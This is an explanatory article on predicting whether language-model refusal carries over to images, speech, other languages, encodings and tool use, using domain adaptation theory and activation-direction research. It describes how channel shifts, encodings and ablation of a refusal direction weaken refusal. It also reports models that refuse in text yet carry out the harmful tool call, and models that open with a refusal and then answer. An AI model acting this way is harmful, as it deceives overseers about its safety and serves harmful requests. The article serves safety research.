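# Predicting when refusal transfers to new kinds of input

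## Refusal, input channels and the question of transfer

A language model refuses when it declines a request because answering it could do harm. Developers teach refusal after the model has learned to write, mostly with typed text, much of it in English. The finished product may then receive a photograph of a handwritten question, a voice recording, a message in Yoruba, encoded text, or a list of software tools that it may operate. The form in which a request reaches the model is called an input channel. Refusal only sometimes carries over from one channel to another, and developers would like to know before release whether it will.

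Domain adaptation theory, a branch of machine-learning theory, deals with classifiers (rules that sort inputs into classes) that learned from one kind of example, the source, and must now sort another kind, the target. For refusal, the source is the distribution of inputs on which developers trained the model to refuse, and the target is the new distribution on which they want it to refuse. If the theory fits, developers should be able to measure the two distributions and predict how far refusal will transfer.

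*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how five models handled unsafe requests in ordinary chat and when they could call tools. A model's chat refusal rate was a poor predictor of its safety with tools. Models refused in text and then made the tool call anyway, in some cases for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

### From prompt to activation

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the splits differ from model to model; one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier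 positions, but not from later ones. A small neural network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, so the vector at each position changes gradually from layer to layer.

The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector (*Ovis-Embedding*, 2026). After the top layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token as output, appends it to the text and runs again.

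Attention only reaches backward, so only the last position of the prompt can draw on the whole request. The model also predicts the first token of its reply there. Research on refusal therefore tends to use the activation at this position, as Foo and Lee (2026) do in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. As a shortcut, they also use the probabilities for the first token, arguing that these should show how inclined a chat model is to refuse because refusals almost always begin with an opener such as "I'm sorry".

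Counting refusal openers measures refusal well for some models and less well for others. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this count with a judge's reading of the full replies. For GPT-5 mini, the count gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judge 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the count was too low, at 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%, because the model opens its refusals conversationally.

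Activations are still convenient for a theory about classifiers, because they represent every prompt, whatever its input channel, as a point in the same space. We can then ask where in that space the model starts to refuse.

### How safety training teaches refusal

Pretraining, the long first stage on a huge body of text, gives a model most of its abilities. Refusal comes later. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts x with good replies y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. Formally, they minimize

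L = −E[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a token given everything before it, and E is the average over the training set. That set is a mixture of ordinary prompts with helpful replies and harmful prompts with refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), about 5% of refusal pairs is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

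The formula has no term for harm. Training rewards the model for refusing the prompts in the harmful part of the mixture, and the model can learn to do so based on any feature that distinguishes those prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful prompts together with some 22,000 generic benign examples refused many harmless requests. Using only 248 benign examples, written to contain the same telltale features as the harmful prompts, gave a much better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. So part of what a model learns to treat as "harmful" can be surface features, which change with the input channel.

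Published datasets show how narrow the data used to teach refusal can be. The developers of the Olmo 3 models publish their training data, and in *Olmo 3* (2025) they list three safety collections in the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. These hold 89,642 of about 2.27 million prompts, or 4%. A separate collection of 98,597 prompts supplies chat in many languages, so the model learns refusal and other languages mainly from different data. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for language-model safety and found that 113 were exclusively English. Most of the 144 are for testing models rather than training them, and companies' private data may well be broader. But labels such as "multilingual" may also be unreliable. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked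 such claims one language at a time and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in the African languages they studied.

After the supervised stage, Olmo 3's developers train the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and a scoring procedure rewards them. Companies have also changed what they reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h·s. A dangerous reply gets no reward however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details can still get a substantial one. The older training taught the model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent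 intent. A model trained the newer way can answer a harmful request with a safe reply that isn't a plain refusal, so anyone who counts refusals has to decide how to classify such replies.

### How images and speech reach the model

Text in another language, encoded text and tool descriptions all reach the model as tokens, just as typed English does. Pictures and sound need additional parts. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the picture or recording into a series of vectors. A connector, usually much smaller, converts these into vectors of the width that the language model uses for its tokens. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that uses a two-layer perceptron to compress each two-by-two block of image features into one "visual token". *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate of one vector per 160 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second question becomes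 about 62 vectors. The language model then processes the picture or sound vectors together with any text.

For refusal, the order in which developers train the parts probably matters more than how they connect them. Foo and Lee describe the usual speech model as a front end attached to a text model that has already had its safety training, and *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes image models the same way. The developers of DeSTA2.5, one of the systems Foo and Lee tested, went furthest. They kept the language model frozen, changing none of its weights, and they also feed it a written transcript of the speech. A frozen model responds to spoken requests with the same weights that learned refusal from text, so if it refuses them less than written requests, the cause must lie in what the front end delivers.

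Not every system fits this pattern. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) reports a stage that trains only a light adapter and keeps the language model frozen, but post-training comes after the encoders are in place, so it can include safety examples with images and sound. Qwen3.5 goes further, with native training on interleaved text, images and video. Joint pretraining makes such a model more likely to understand an image, but whether its refusal extends to images depends on what its safety data contained.

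### Measuring transfer

The question of transfer is what a model's refusal rates will be in the target channel, given its rates in the source channel. Each channel has two measurable rates, one for harmful requests and one for benign requests. The two sets of requests cover matching topics, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything about chemistry.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, call the difference between them the harm gap:

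harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched benign requests

A gap of 1 means that the model refuses every harmful request and no benign one. At 0, its refusals have nothing to do with harm. Most tests of new channels send only harmful requests, and an invented example shows what they miss. Suppose three models behave identically on typed English and differ on images:

| Model and channel | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Harm gap |
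|---|---|---|---|
| All three, typed English | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Model A, images | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Model B, images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Model C, images | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Model B no longer distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, while C still does so fairly well. The harmful column alone doesn't show this, because A and B tie for first place there, with refusal seeming to have improved in both, and C comes last. Zhang and colleagues found a real case like B. Under one encoding, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both harmful and benign requests, although the two refusal rates had differed by 0.82 in plain text.

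The gap between the two refusal rates is not sufficient either. A lax model that refuses 0.60 of harmful and 0.05 of benign requests has the same gap, 0.55, as an overcautious one that refuses 0.95 and 0.40. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two measures from signal detection theory that distinguish such models. The first, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, measures the threshold for refusing and is lower for a model that refuses more. Both models in this example have a d′ of about 1.9, but c is about +0.7 for the first and −0.7 for the second. A forecast of transfer has to predict both d′ and c correctly, which is a reason to report the two refusal rates and not just their difference.

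It also matters whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* distinguishes the model's own written refusals from the actions of two classifiers, one that can stop a request and another that can stop a reply. On one set of difficult but benign prompts, the input classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself wrote refusals to only a further 6.2%. The classifier had its own training data, so predicting how its refusals transfer is a separate problem from predicting how the model's do, and a single refusal rate for the whole product mixes the two.

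Refusal rates measure a model's decisions, but many studies look instead at a score behind the decision, such as a prompt's position along some direction in activation space. They summarize this score with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Perfect separation gives 1, and scoring at random gives 0.5 on average. If three harmful requests score 4, 6 and 7 and three benign ones score 1, 2 and 5, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

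Suppose the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 3.5. It then refuses all three harmful requests and one benign one. If a new channel lowers every score by 4, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.89, but no score reaches 3.5, so the model refuses nothing. Foo and Lee note that AUROC depends only on ranks, which suits their purpose. It is not enough for forecasting refusal, because a model can have a near-perfect AUROC in the target and still refuse no harmful requests there.

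### Mismatched generalization and the three outcomes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the informal explanation for failures of transfer. They examined models from spring 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and proposed that safety training fails in two ways. The first is conflict between objectives, since the same model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The second is what they called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers more data, and more varied data, than safety training, so the model understands some inputs on which it was never trained to refuse, and it responds to them without regard to safety. They added that scale alone would not help and might make matters worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input.

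Researchers still use the idea in 2026, and it describes failures of refusal well but predicts them poorly. Almost every prompt is, strictly speaking, absent from the safety data, yet models routinely refuse new prompts. To make predictions, the idea needs a measure of how far a prompt is from the safety data and an account of how far it can be before refusal fails. The idea also predicts the wrong behavior in some cases. Wei and colleagues expected models to comply outside the region that safety training covers, but the Llama model refused when prompts were encoded.

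The definition also requires that the model understand the input, which is easy to overlook when counting results. When a harmful request arrives in a new channel, the model may fail to understand it, understand it and refuse, or understand it and comply. Only the last two outcomes are evidence about whether refusal transferred. Wei and colleagues used an "unclear" label for replies that were off topic or showed no understanding. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) likewise counts repetitive or uncertain replies as neither refusal nor harmful compliance, so the two rates need not add up to one.

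Labels on replies aren't enough, though, because a model may refuse a request it can't read. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B could decode none of the text in a second encoding and refused every request, harmful or benign. They treat this as a decoding failure and don't report a harm gap for it. This is sensible because a later version that has learned to read the encoding may immediately stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers can detect decoding failures by testing separately whether the model can read the channel.

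In the *MMAligner* experiments with images, most failures to refuse were cases where the model read the harmful request and complied, rather than misreading it. Zhang and colleagues used another model to sort the replies that four models gave when they failed to refuse harmful requests. Depending on the model, between 83% and 98% of those replies engaged at least partly with the harmful intent, and between 1% and 16% were off topic.

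## The domain adaptation bound and what it can promise

Domain adaptation theory has the measure of distance that the idea of mismatched generalization lacks, and an inequality that limits how much worse a classifier can do in the target than in the source. Much of the later work starts from the version that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved:

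target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Developers can measure the source error by testing a model on typed text. If they also knew that the divergence and λ were small, they would have a guarantee for the new channel before testing refusal there. For refusal, though, the divergence is usually large and λ is usually unknown.

### The terms, translated into refusal

The theorem covers binary classifiers. For refusal, an input x is an activation, and a classifier h gives h(x) = 1 when it refuses and h(x) = 0 when it complies. The true labeling function f(x) is the probability that a prompt with activation x is harmful. S and T are the distributions of activations from the source and target channels, and f may differ between them. The source error εₛ(h) is the average of |h(x) − f(x)| over S, which is the share of source prompts that the model wrongly refuses or wrongly answers. The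 target error εₜ(h) is the same average over T.

If half of the prompts are harmful, the error equals (1 − harm gap)/2. A model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of benign typed requests has a source error of 0.10. If it refuses 95% of both harmful and benign requests sent as images, its target error is 0.50.

The bound covers every classifier in a class H, which the person applying the theory chooses in advance. H is often the class of linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation with a threshold. Whether a language model refuses depends on all the layers after that activation, so the bound applies to the model only if some classifier in H makes the same decisions.

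The divergence compares how often classifiers disagree with each other in the two channels. Any two members of H, h and h′, disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these shares that any pair can produce:

d(S, T) = 2 × max |Pr over S that h(x) ≠ h′(x) − Pr over T that h(x) ≠ h′(x)|

The HΔH-divergence ranges from 0 to 2. The Δ stands for the symmetric difference, the set of inputs on which two classifiers disagree. A large value means that two rules for refusing could agree on nearly all typed requests and still disagree on most images. Training on typed requests would then do little to favor the rule that works on images.

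Ben-David and colleagues chose this measure over a simpler one, the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T assign to the same set of inputs. Nobody can estimate the simpler measure accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also includes differences that no classifier in H could detect, which inflates the bound.

The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. It depends on the activations and the correct labels, not on what the model currently does. Suppose harmful typed requests and benign images lie at one end of some direction in activation space, and benign typed requests and harmful images lie at the other. A classifier that uses only this direction must then get one of the channels wrong, so λ is large unless H contains a classifier that uses something else.

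### Why the inequality holds

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let εₛ(h, h′) be the share of source inputs on which h and h′ disagree, and let εₜ(h, h′) be the same share for target inputs. Let h* be the classifier whose joint error is λ.

1. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong about it too or h and h* disagree. So εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(h*) + εₜ(h, h*).
2. Both h and h* belong to H, so their rates of disagreement in the two channels differ by at most half the divergence. So εₜ(h, h*) ≤ εₛ(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T).
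3. If h and h* disagree about a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So εₛ(h, h*) ≤ εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*).

Putting these together gives

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*)

and the last two terms add up to λ.

The argument doesn't depend on how developers trained h, so it holds for a language model as well as for the spam filters that Ben-David and colleagues had in mind. Most of the slack comes from step 2, which replaces the difference for the one pair that matters, h and h*, with the largest difference for any pair in H.

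### Estimating the divergence

A classifier that tries to tell the channels apart gives an estimate of the divergence, and it needs no labels for harm. The researcher collects equal numbers of activations from both channels, marks each with its channel, and trains a classifier from H to predict the mark. If its error rate is e, the estimate is

proxy distance = 2(1 − 2e)

To derive this, suppose the classifier labels a share a of target inputs and a share b of source inputs as target. Its error is e = ½[(1 − a) + b], so a − b = 1 − 2e, and doubling this difference gives the formula, 2(1 − 2e). The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and 2 when it is perfect (e = 0).

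With a source error of 0.18, which corresponds to a harm gap of 0.64 on balanced prompts, and with λ set to 0, the bound works out as follows:

| Error of the channel classifier, e | Proxy distance | Half of it | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 1.16 |

The bound in the last row is vacuous, since no model's error rate can exceed 1. Improving refusal on typed text would barely lower the bound, because even a model that made no errors on typed text would have a bound of 0.98. For the model in the table, the bound would fall below 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip, only if the channel classifier were wrong more than a third of the time.

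Even these figures are too favorable. The proxy distance measures how well a single classifier can tell the two domains apart, while the theorem's divergence is based on disagreements between pairs of classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues note that the proxy is only a lower bound on that divergence. Finding an upper bound is computationally intractable for linear classifiers. So the proxy can show that the guarantee is vacuous, but a small proxy distance doesn't by itself establish a guarantee.

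Sample size is another obstacle. With m unlabeled inputs from each channel, the full theorem adds a term for sampling error,

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that the class can sort in every possible way. For linear classifiers on activations of 4,096 numbers, v is 4,097. At 95% confidence, bringing this term down to 0.1 takes about 260 million prompts per channel.

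The same flexibility can produce a false alarm. A linear classifier on 4,096 numbers can almost always separate one set of 2,000 activations from another without error, even if both sets come from typed English. The error e must therefore be measured on prompts that the classifier did not see in training.

### Why a vacuous bound does not predict failure

Input channels are nearly always easy to tell apart. Bouvier, Very and colleagues point out in *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) that for high-dimensional data such as text and images, the source and target distributions often don't overlap at all. Activations tend to preserve the difference. A model has to keep track of the language of a question to reply in it, and vectors from an image encoder enter the model by a different route than word tokens do. A linear classifier trained on thousands of activation values needs only one consistent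 difference among them to separate the channels.

A large divergence between channels doesn't have to affect refusal. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, a harm score and a channel marker. The marker is 0 for typed text and 1 for images, while harmful and benign requests get the same harm scores in both channels. The model refuses whenever the harm score is above zero. A classifier that reads the marker separates the channels perfectly, so the divergence is 2, its maximum, and the bound guarantees nothing. But the model ignores the marker, so its error is the same on images as on text.

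So a bound of 1.16 gives a developer no guarantee from this theorem and no evidence about whether refusal will fail. More generally, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the bound is always vacuous if the class contains a classifier that perfectly separates source from target.

Distances could still be useful for ranking channels. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other kinds of product as sources. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above ½, so the bound was too loose to be a useful estimate of the error. Yet the more distant sources led to higher target error. For refusal, the distances may be too close together to rank channels this way. Channel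 classifiers with errors of 0.01 and 0.001 give distances of 1.96 and 1.996, and such small differences near the maximum may reflect the choice of prompts as much as the channels themselves.

The divergence also depends on the class H. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two intermingled samples that a linear classifier fails to separate and a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the same data have two very different divergences. One could therefore get a smaller divergence by choosing weaker classifiers, or by first reducing each activation to a few numbers. But Bouvier and colleagues give a standard result that moving to a less informative representation can never raise the divergence or lower λ. A smaller divergence therefore helps only if λ has not grown to match, and λ is the harder term to measure.

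### The joint error needs target labels

Calculating λ requires correctly labeled target inputs, because λ depends on how well a classifier does in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labeled target data to estimate λ would have no need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they assume λ is negligible, reasoning that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product.

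Estimating λ requires labels for the new kind of input, but a researcher who has those labels can measure the target error directly. With a set of images marked harmful or benign, for example, they can send the images to the model and count the refusals, without estimating a divergence, choosing a class H or allowing for slack. Many test sets come with such labels because their makers convert typed requests whose labels they already know. The bound would be most useful for unlabeled material, such as recordings from real users, but λ is unknown for that material.

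Later theory has mostly shifted this difficulty to other terms in the bound. Redko and colleagues tabulate two dozen families of bounds that use many different measures of distance, and two-thirds of them contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) replaces λ with the average difference between the correct source and target labels for the same input. This term is easier to interpret because it directly measures whether an activation that signals harm in text also signals harm in images, but it still depends on the target labels.

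In practice, anyone who uses the bound assumes that λ is small. For refusal, this assumption has some support, because a dangerous request stays dangerous when someone translates it or reads it aloud. But λ depends on the model's activations, which can differ so much between two versions of a request with the same meaning that no single simple rule works for both.

### What no method can do without target labels

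*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, in general, no method can avoid the problem, even by studying the unlabeled target inputs more closely. The paper considers three assumptions: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, which means that each input has the same right label wherever it occurs. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift with only one of them is not enough for any method that gets no target labels, however much other data it receives.

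In one of their examples, source inputs lie on a line at the odd multiples of a tiny step, and target inputs lie at the even multiples. All source inputs have the label 0 and all target inputs the label 1. For classifiers that split the line at a single threshold, the two distributions look almost identical, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no input occurs in both distributions. A threshold that is perfect on the source gets nearly every target input wrong, and λ is close to 1.

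As in this example, no two inputs from the different channels are identical, because a photograph is never identical to a typed sentence. The assumption that identical inputs have identical labels is therefore automatically true across the two channels and provides no information about refusal.

The proof of the theorems compares two hypothetical worlds with the same labeled source data and the same unlabeled target data, but opposite labels for every target example. A method receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its target error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them must be one half or more.

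The same reasoning limits forecasts. Suppose a refusal rule would have a target error of 0.1 in one world and therefore 0.9 in the other. A forecaster who sees only the shared evidence has to give the same number in both worlds, so the forecast will be off by at least 0.4 in one of them.

*Impossibility Theorems* also examines the popular remedy of giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. The paper describes two tasks with indistinguishable training data. Reweighting cuts the target error from 1 to nearly 0 in one task but raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the other.

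These are worst-case results, and developers don't need to worry about a world in which every harmful image is really benign. But ruling out that world relies on knowledge about the target labels that didn't come from the data. The theorems show that a forecast of refusal has to rest on some assumption of this kind, so the forecaster should state it. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also identified settings where unlabeled target data provably helps.

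### When the two channels look the same

A large divergence can make the bound vacuous. Some training methods try to reduce the divergence by making the activations from both channels similar, but Zhao and colleagues showed that matching activations and a low source error together don't guarantee a low target error.

Their counterexample again uses points on a line. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes on either, so λ is 0. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 aligns the inputs. Both then fill the interval from 0 to 1, so the divergence is 0, but their labels are now opposites. Any classifier that is right about a point for the source is wrong about it for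 the target, so source and target error always sum to 1, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

The trouble is not confined to contrived examples. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound that applies whenever the two channels contain different shares of each label:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (L − A)²

Here L is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label shares in the two channels, and A is the same distance between the two distributions of activations. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The inequality requires L to be at least as large as A.

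Suppose that half of the source prompts are harmful but only 5% of the target prompts are, and that training has made the activation distributions match perfectly, so that A = 0. Then L is about 0.45, and the inequality implies that the two errors sum to at least 0.10. A more direct argument gives a stronger bound here. Because the activations have the same distribution in both channels, the model refuses the same share r of prompts in both. Its source error is at least |0.5 − r| and its target error is at least |0.05 − r|, so the two errors sum to at least 0.45. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their inequality isn't the tightest possible, and in their own counterexample it gives a lower bound of 0 when the true sum is 1.

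In experiments with three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to make source and target features indistinguishable. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten rounds of training and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. The fall in target accuracy would be expected from the lower bound, because the collections contain the ten digits in different proportions.

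For a language model without such training, the lower bound usually doesn't apply, because the model's channels are easy to tell apart, so A is close to 1 and larger than L. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) notes that the condition is also hard to check in practice, since L depends on target labels. The result is mainly a warning against inferring from a small distance between activations that refusal has transferred.

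### Narrower divergences for the classifier in use

The original bound takes the worst case over all pairs of classifiers, although a developer cares about one classifier, the rule by which the finished model refuses. Rosenfeld and Garg keep that rule fixed. For two classifiers h and h′ they define the disagreement discrepancy

Δ(h, h′) = εₜ(h, h′) − εₛ(h, h′)

This is how much more often the two disagree in the target than in the source. If f is the true labeling, then by definition

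εₜ(h) = εₛ(h) + Δ(h, f)

with no inequality and no λ. The catch is that f is unknown in the target. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. They then assume that the truth is no less favorable to h than this critic, and put the critic's discrepancy in place of Δ(h, f).

In the earlier example with a harm score and a channel marker, suppose that the model refuses half of the requests in each channel. A linear critic can copy the model's decisions on typed text and use the marker to call every image benign, or every image harmful. Either way it disagrees with the model on half of the images, so Δ is 0.5. It can't copy the model's decisions on text and reverse them on images, because that would take a nonlinear rule. With a source error of 0.18, the bound falls from 1.18 to 0.68.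 That is still higher than the error rate of a coin flip, but it rules out error rates above 0.68 on images, which the old bound couldn't do. The bound stays this high because of the two critics that label all images the same way, and a developer who knows that the images include both harmful and benign requests can dismiss both.

The sampling term also shrinks. With n prompts from each channel, it is √[5 log(1/δ) / (2n)], or 0.087 for 1,000 prompts per channel at 95% confidence, provided the researcher tests the critic on prompts it was not trained on. The term no longer depends on the number of dimensions, because the assumption about the critic makes that dependence unnecessary.

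Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on a wide range of image-classification benchmarks. The bound held in effectively all cases and stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Competing methods that estimate accuracy from unlabeled data did well on average, but tended to overestimate accuracy when it was low. These tests didn't cover refusal, though, and Rosenfeld and Garg stress that any bound under distribution shift requires assumptions. Their bound fails if harm in the new channel follows a rule too complicated for the critics to express.

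The bound can also fail because the search for a critic was too weak. Counting disagreements gives a function that jumps between 0 and 1, which standard training can't optimize, so researchers use a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that earlier substitutes, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can miss the worst critic even with unlimited data. With their replacement, they found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the settings they tried, and it did especially well on adversarially chosen target data. This matters for safety because a critic that is too weak makes the bound too low, which makes the developer too confident.

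### Where refusal strains the assumptions

The bound counts all mistakes equally, but for a developer, answering one request for help with a weapon may be worse than refusing a hundred cooking questions. In *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, Mohri describes a generalization called discrepancy, which replaces the count of disagreements with any chosen loss. The proof above still holds if answering a harmful request has, say, ten times the loss of refusing a benign one. But the loss is then no longer symmetric, and the two values are swapped in the source half of λ, where step 3 assigns the best joint classifier a loss of 1 for each harmful source request it answers and 10 for each benign one it refuses. A bound of 1 is also no longer vacuous, because the average loss can now reach 10.

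A single error rate also combines two kinds of mistake, complying with harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. On balanced prompts in the new channel, a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both have a target error of 0.5. A developer can bound the two refusal rates separately by comparing harmful source prompts only with harmful target prompts, and benign only with benign. The joint error is then zero, because "always refuse" is right about every harmful prompt in either channel and "always comply" is right about every benign one. But this comparison requires labels for the target prompts, and with those labels the developer could measure the refusal rates directly.

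Ben-David and colleagues assume that the target inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. People who want a harmful answer violate this assumption because they can watch how the model responds, keep what works and rephrase what doesn't, which shifts the distribution of requests toward the places where refusal is weakest. A low average error rate gives little protection against them. If a model wrongly answers 1% of the harmful requests in a new channel, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Marchant and colleagues' adversarial tests check only whether an estimate of the discrepancy stays reliable on hostile data, not whether the model does.

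The theorem also requires a label, while a language model writes a reply. A judge can label each reply as a refusal or not, but safe partial answers would then count as errors in the two-class theory because they aren't refusals, even though GPT-5's training rewards them. A loss that scores the harm in the whole reply would handle these answers better, and discrepancy can be defined with such a loss. The loss would then depend on everything the model writes, including text after an opening refusal, and not only on the activation at the end of the prompt.

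The bound applies even less directly to replies that lead to actions. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, use it to organize a survey of 232 works, with its terms naming different sources of failure. They describe it as an analogy for robot policies, not a guarantee of control or a computable transferability score. The theorem covers one decision about one input, but a robot's mistakes change what it observes next, so errors build up. A language model that calls tools is in a similar position, because the result of each call becomes part of its next input.

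## How refusal is represented inside a model

The error bound treats a language model as a single rule that turns an activation into a decision. To see where a new channel could disrupt that rule, it helps to divide refusal into four steps:

1. The model reads the input, so its activations reflect what the request means.
2. It recognizes harm, so harmful requests produce different activations from benign ones.
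3. Its later layers compare the strength of this recognition with a boundary.
4. If the recognition exceeds the boundary, the model writes a refusal.

Failure at each step has different symptoms. Mistral-7B failed at the first step when it couldn't decode an encoding and refused every request. If the second step fails, harmful and benign requests get similar activations and d′ falls. If only the third step fails, the activations still differ but harmful requests fall short of the boundary, so d′ can stay high while c rises. GPT-5 mini sometimes fails at the fourth step, opening with a refusal phrase and then answering.

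Real models don't divide the work this neatly, but experiments on activations can partly separate the second step from the last two.

### Directions in activation space

Most of these experiments start by comparing the average activations of two sets of prompts:

v = (average of x over harmful prompts) − (average of x over harmless prompts)

Dividing this difference in means by its length gives a unit vector r. The dot product r · x, where x is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, gives a prompt's position along that direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

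Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, −3) for harmless ones. Then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average lies at position 2.6 along r, and the harmless average at −2.4. A new prompt with activation (2, 1) lies at 2.0.

The refusal boundary is the position beyond which the model refuses. With a boundary at 0.5, this model would refuse the new prompt. The boundary summarizes how the later layers respond and isn't stored in any single weight, so researchers have to infer it from behavior. It can move when another part of the input changes, such as an accompanying image.

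The difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts were mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, v would partly measure grammar. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found signs of such a mixture. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, lowered its score on a test of truthfulness from 55.8 to 47.8. They also searched for a direction that affects refusal but changes replies to harmless prompts as little as possible. Removing this direction lowered the score only to 51.4, so about half of the original drop came from removing something that refusal didn't need.

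### What removing and adding a direction can test

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may have nothing to do with the model's decision to refuse. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model runs and measuring how this affects its refusals.

Ablation removes a direction r by subtracting each activation's component along it, which puts every prompt at position 0. If the model then refuses fewer harmful requests, its refusals depended on that component. Adding the direction, a form of steering, moves every prompt the same distance toward refusal. If the model then refuses harmless requests, adding the direction was enough to cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues found directions that had both effects.

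*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* repeated the removal test in 2026 and reported that removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of benign requests stayed at 0%. So most refusals depended on the direction, but not all of them.

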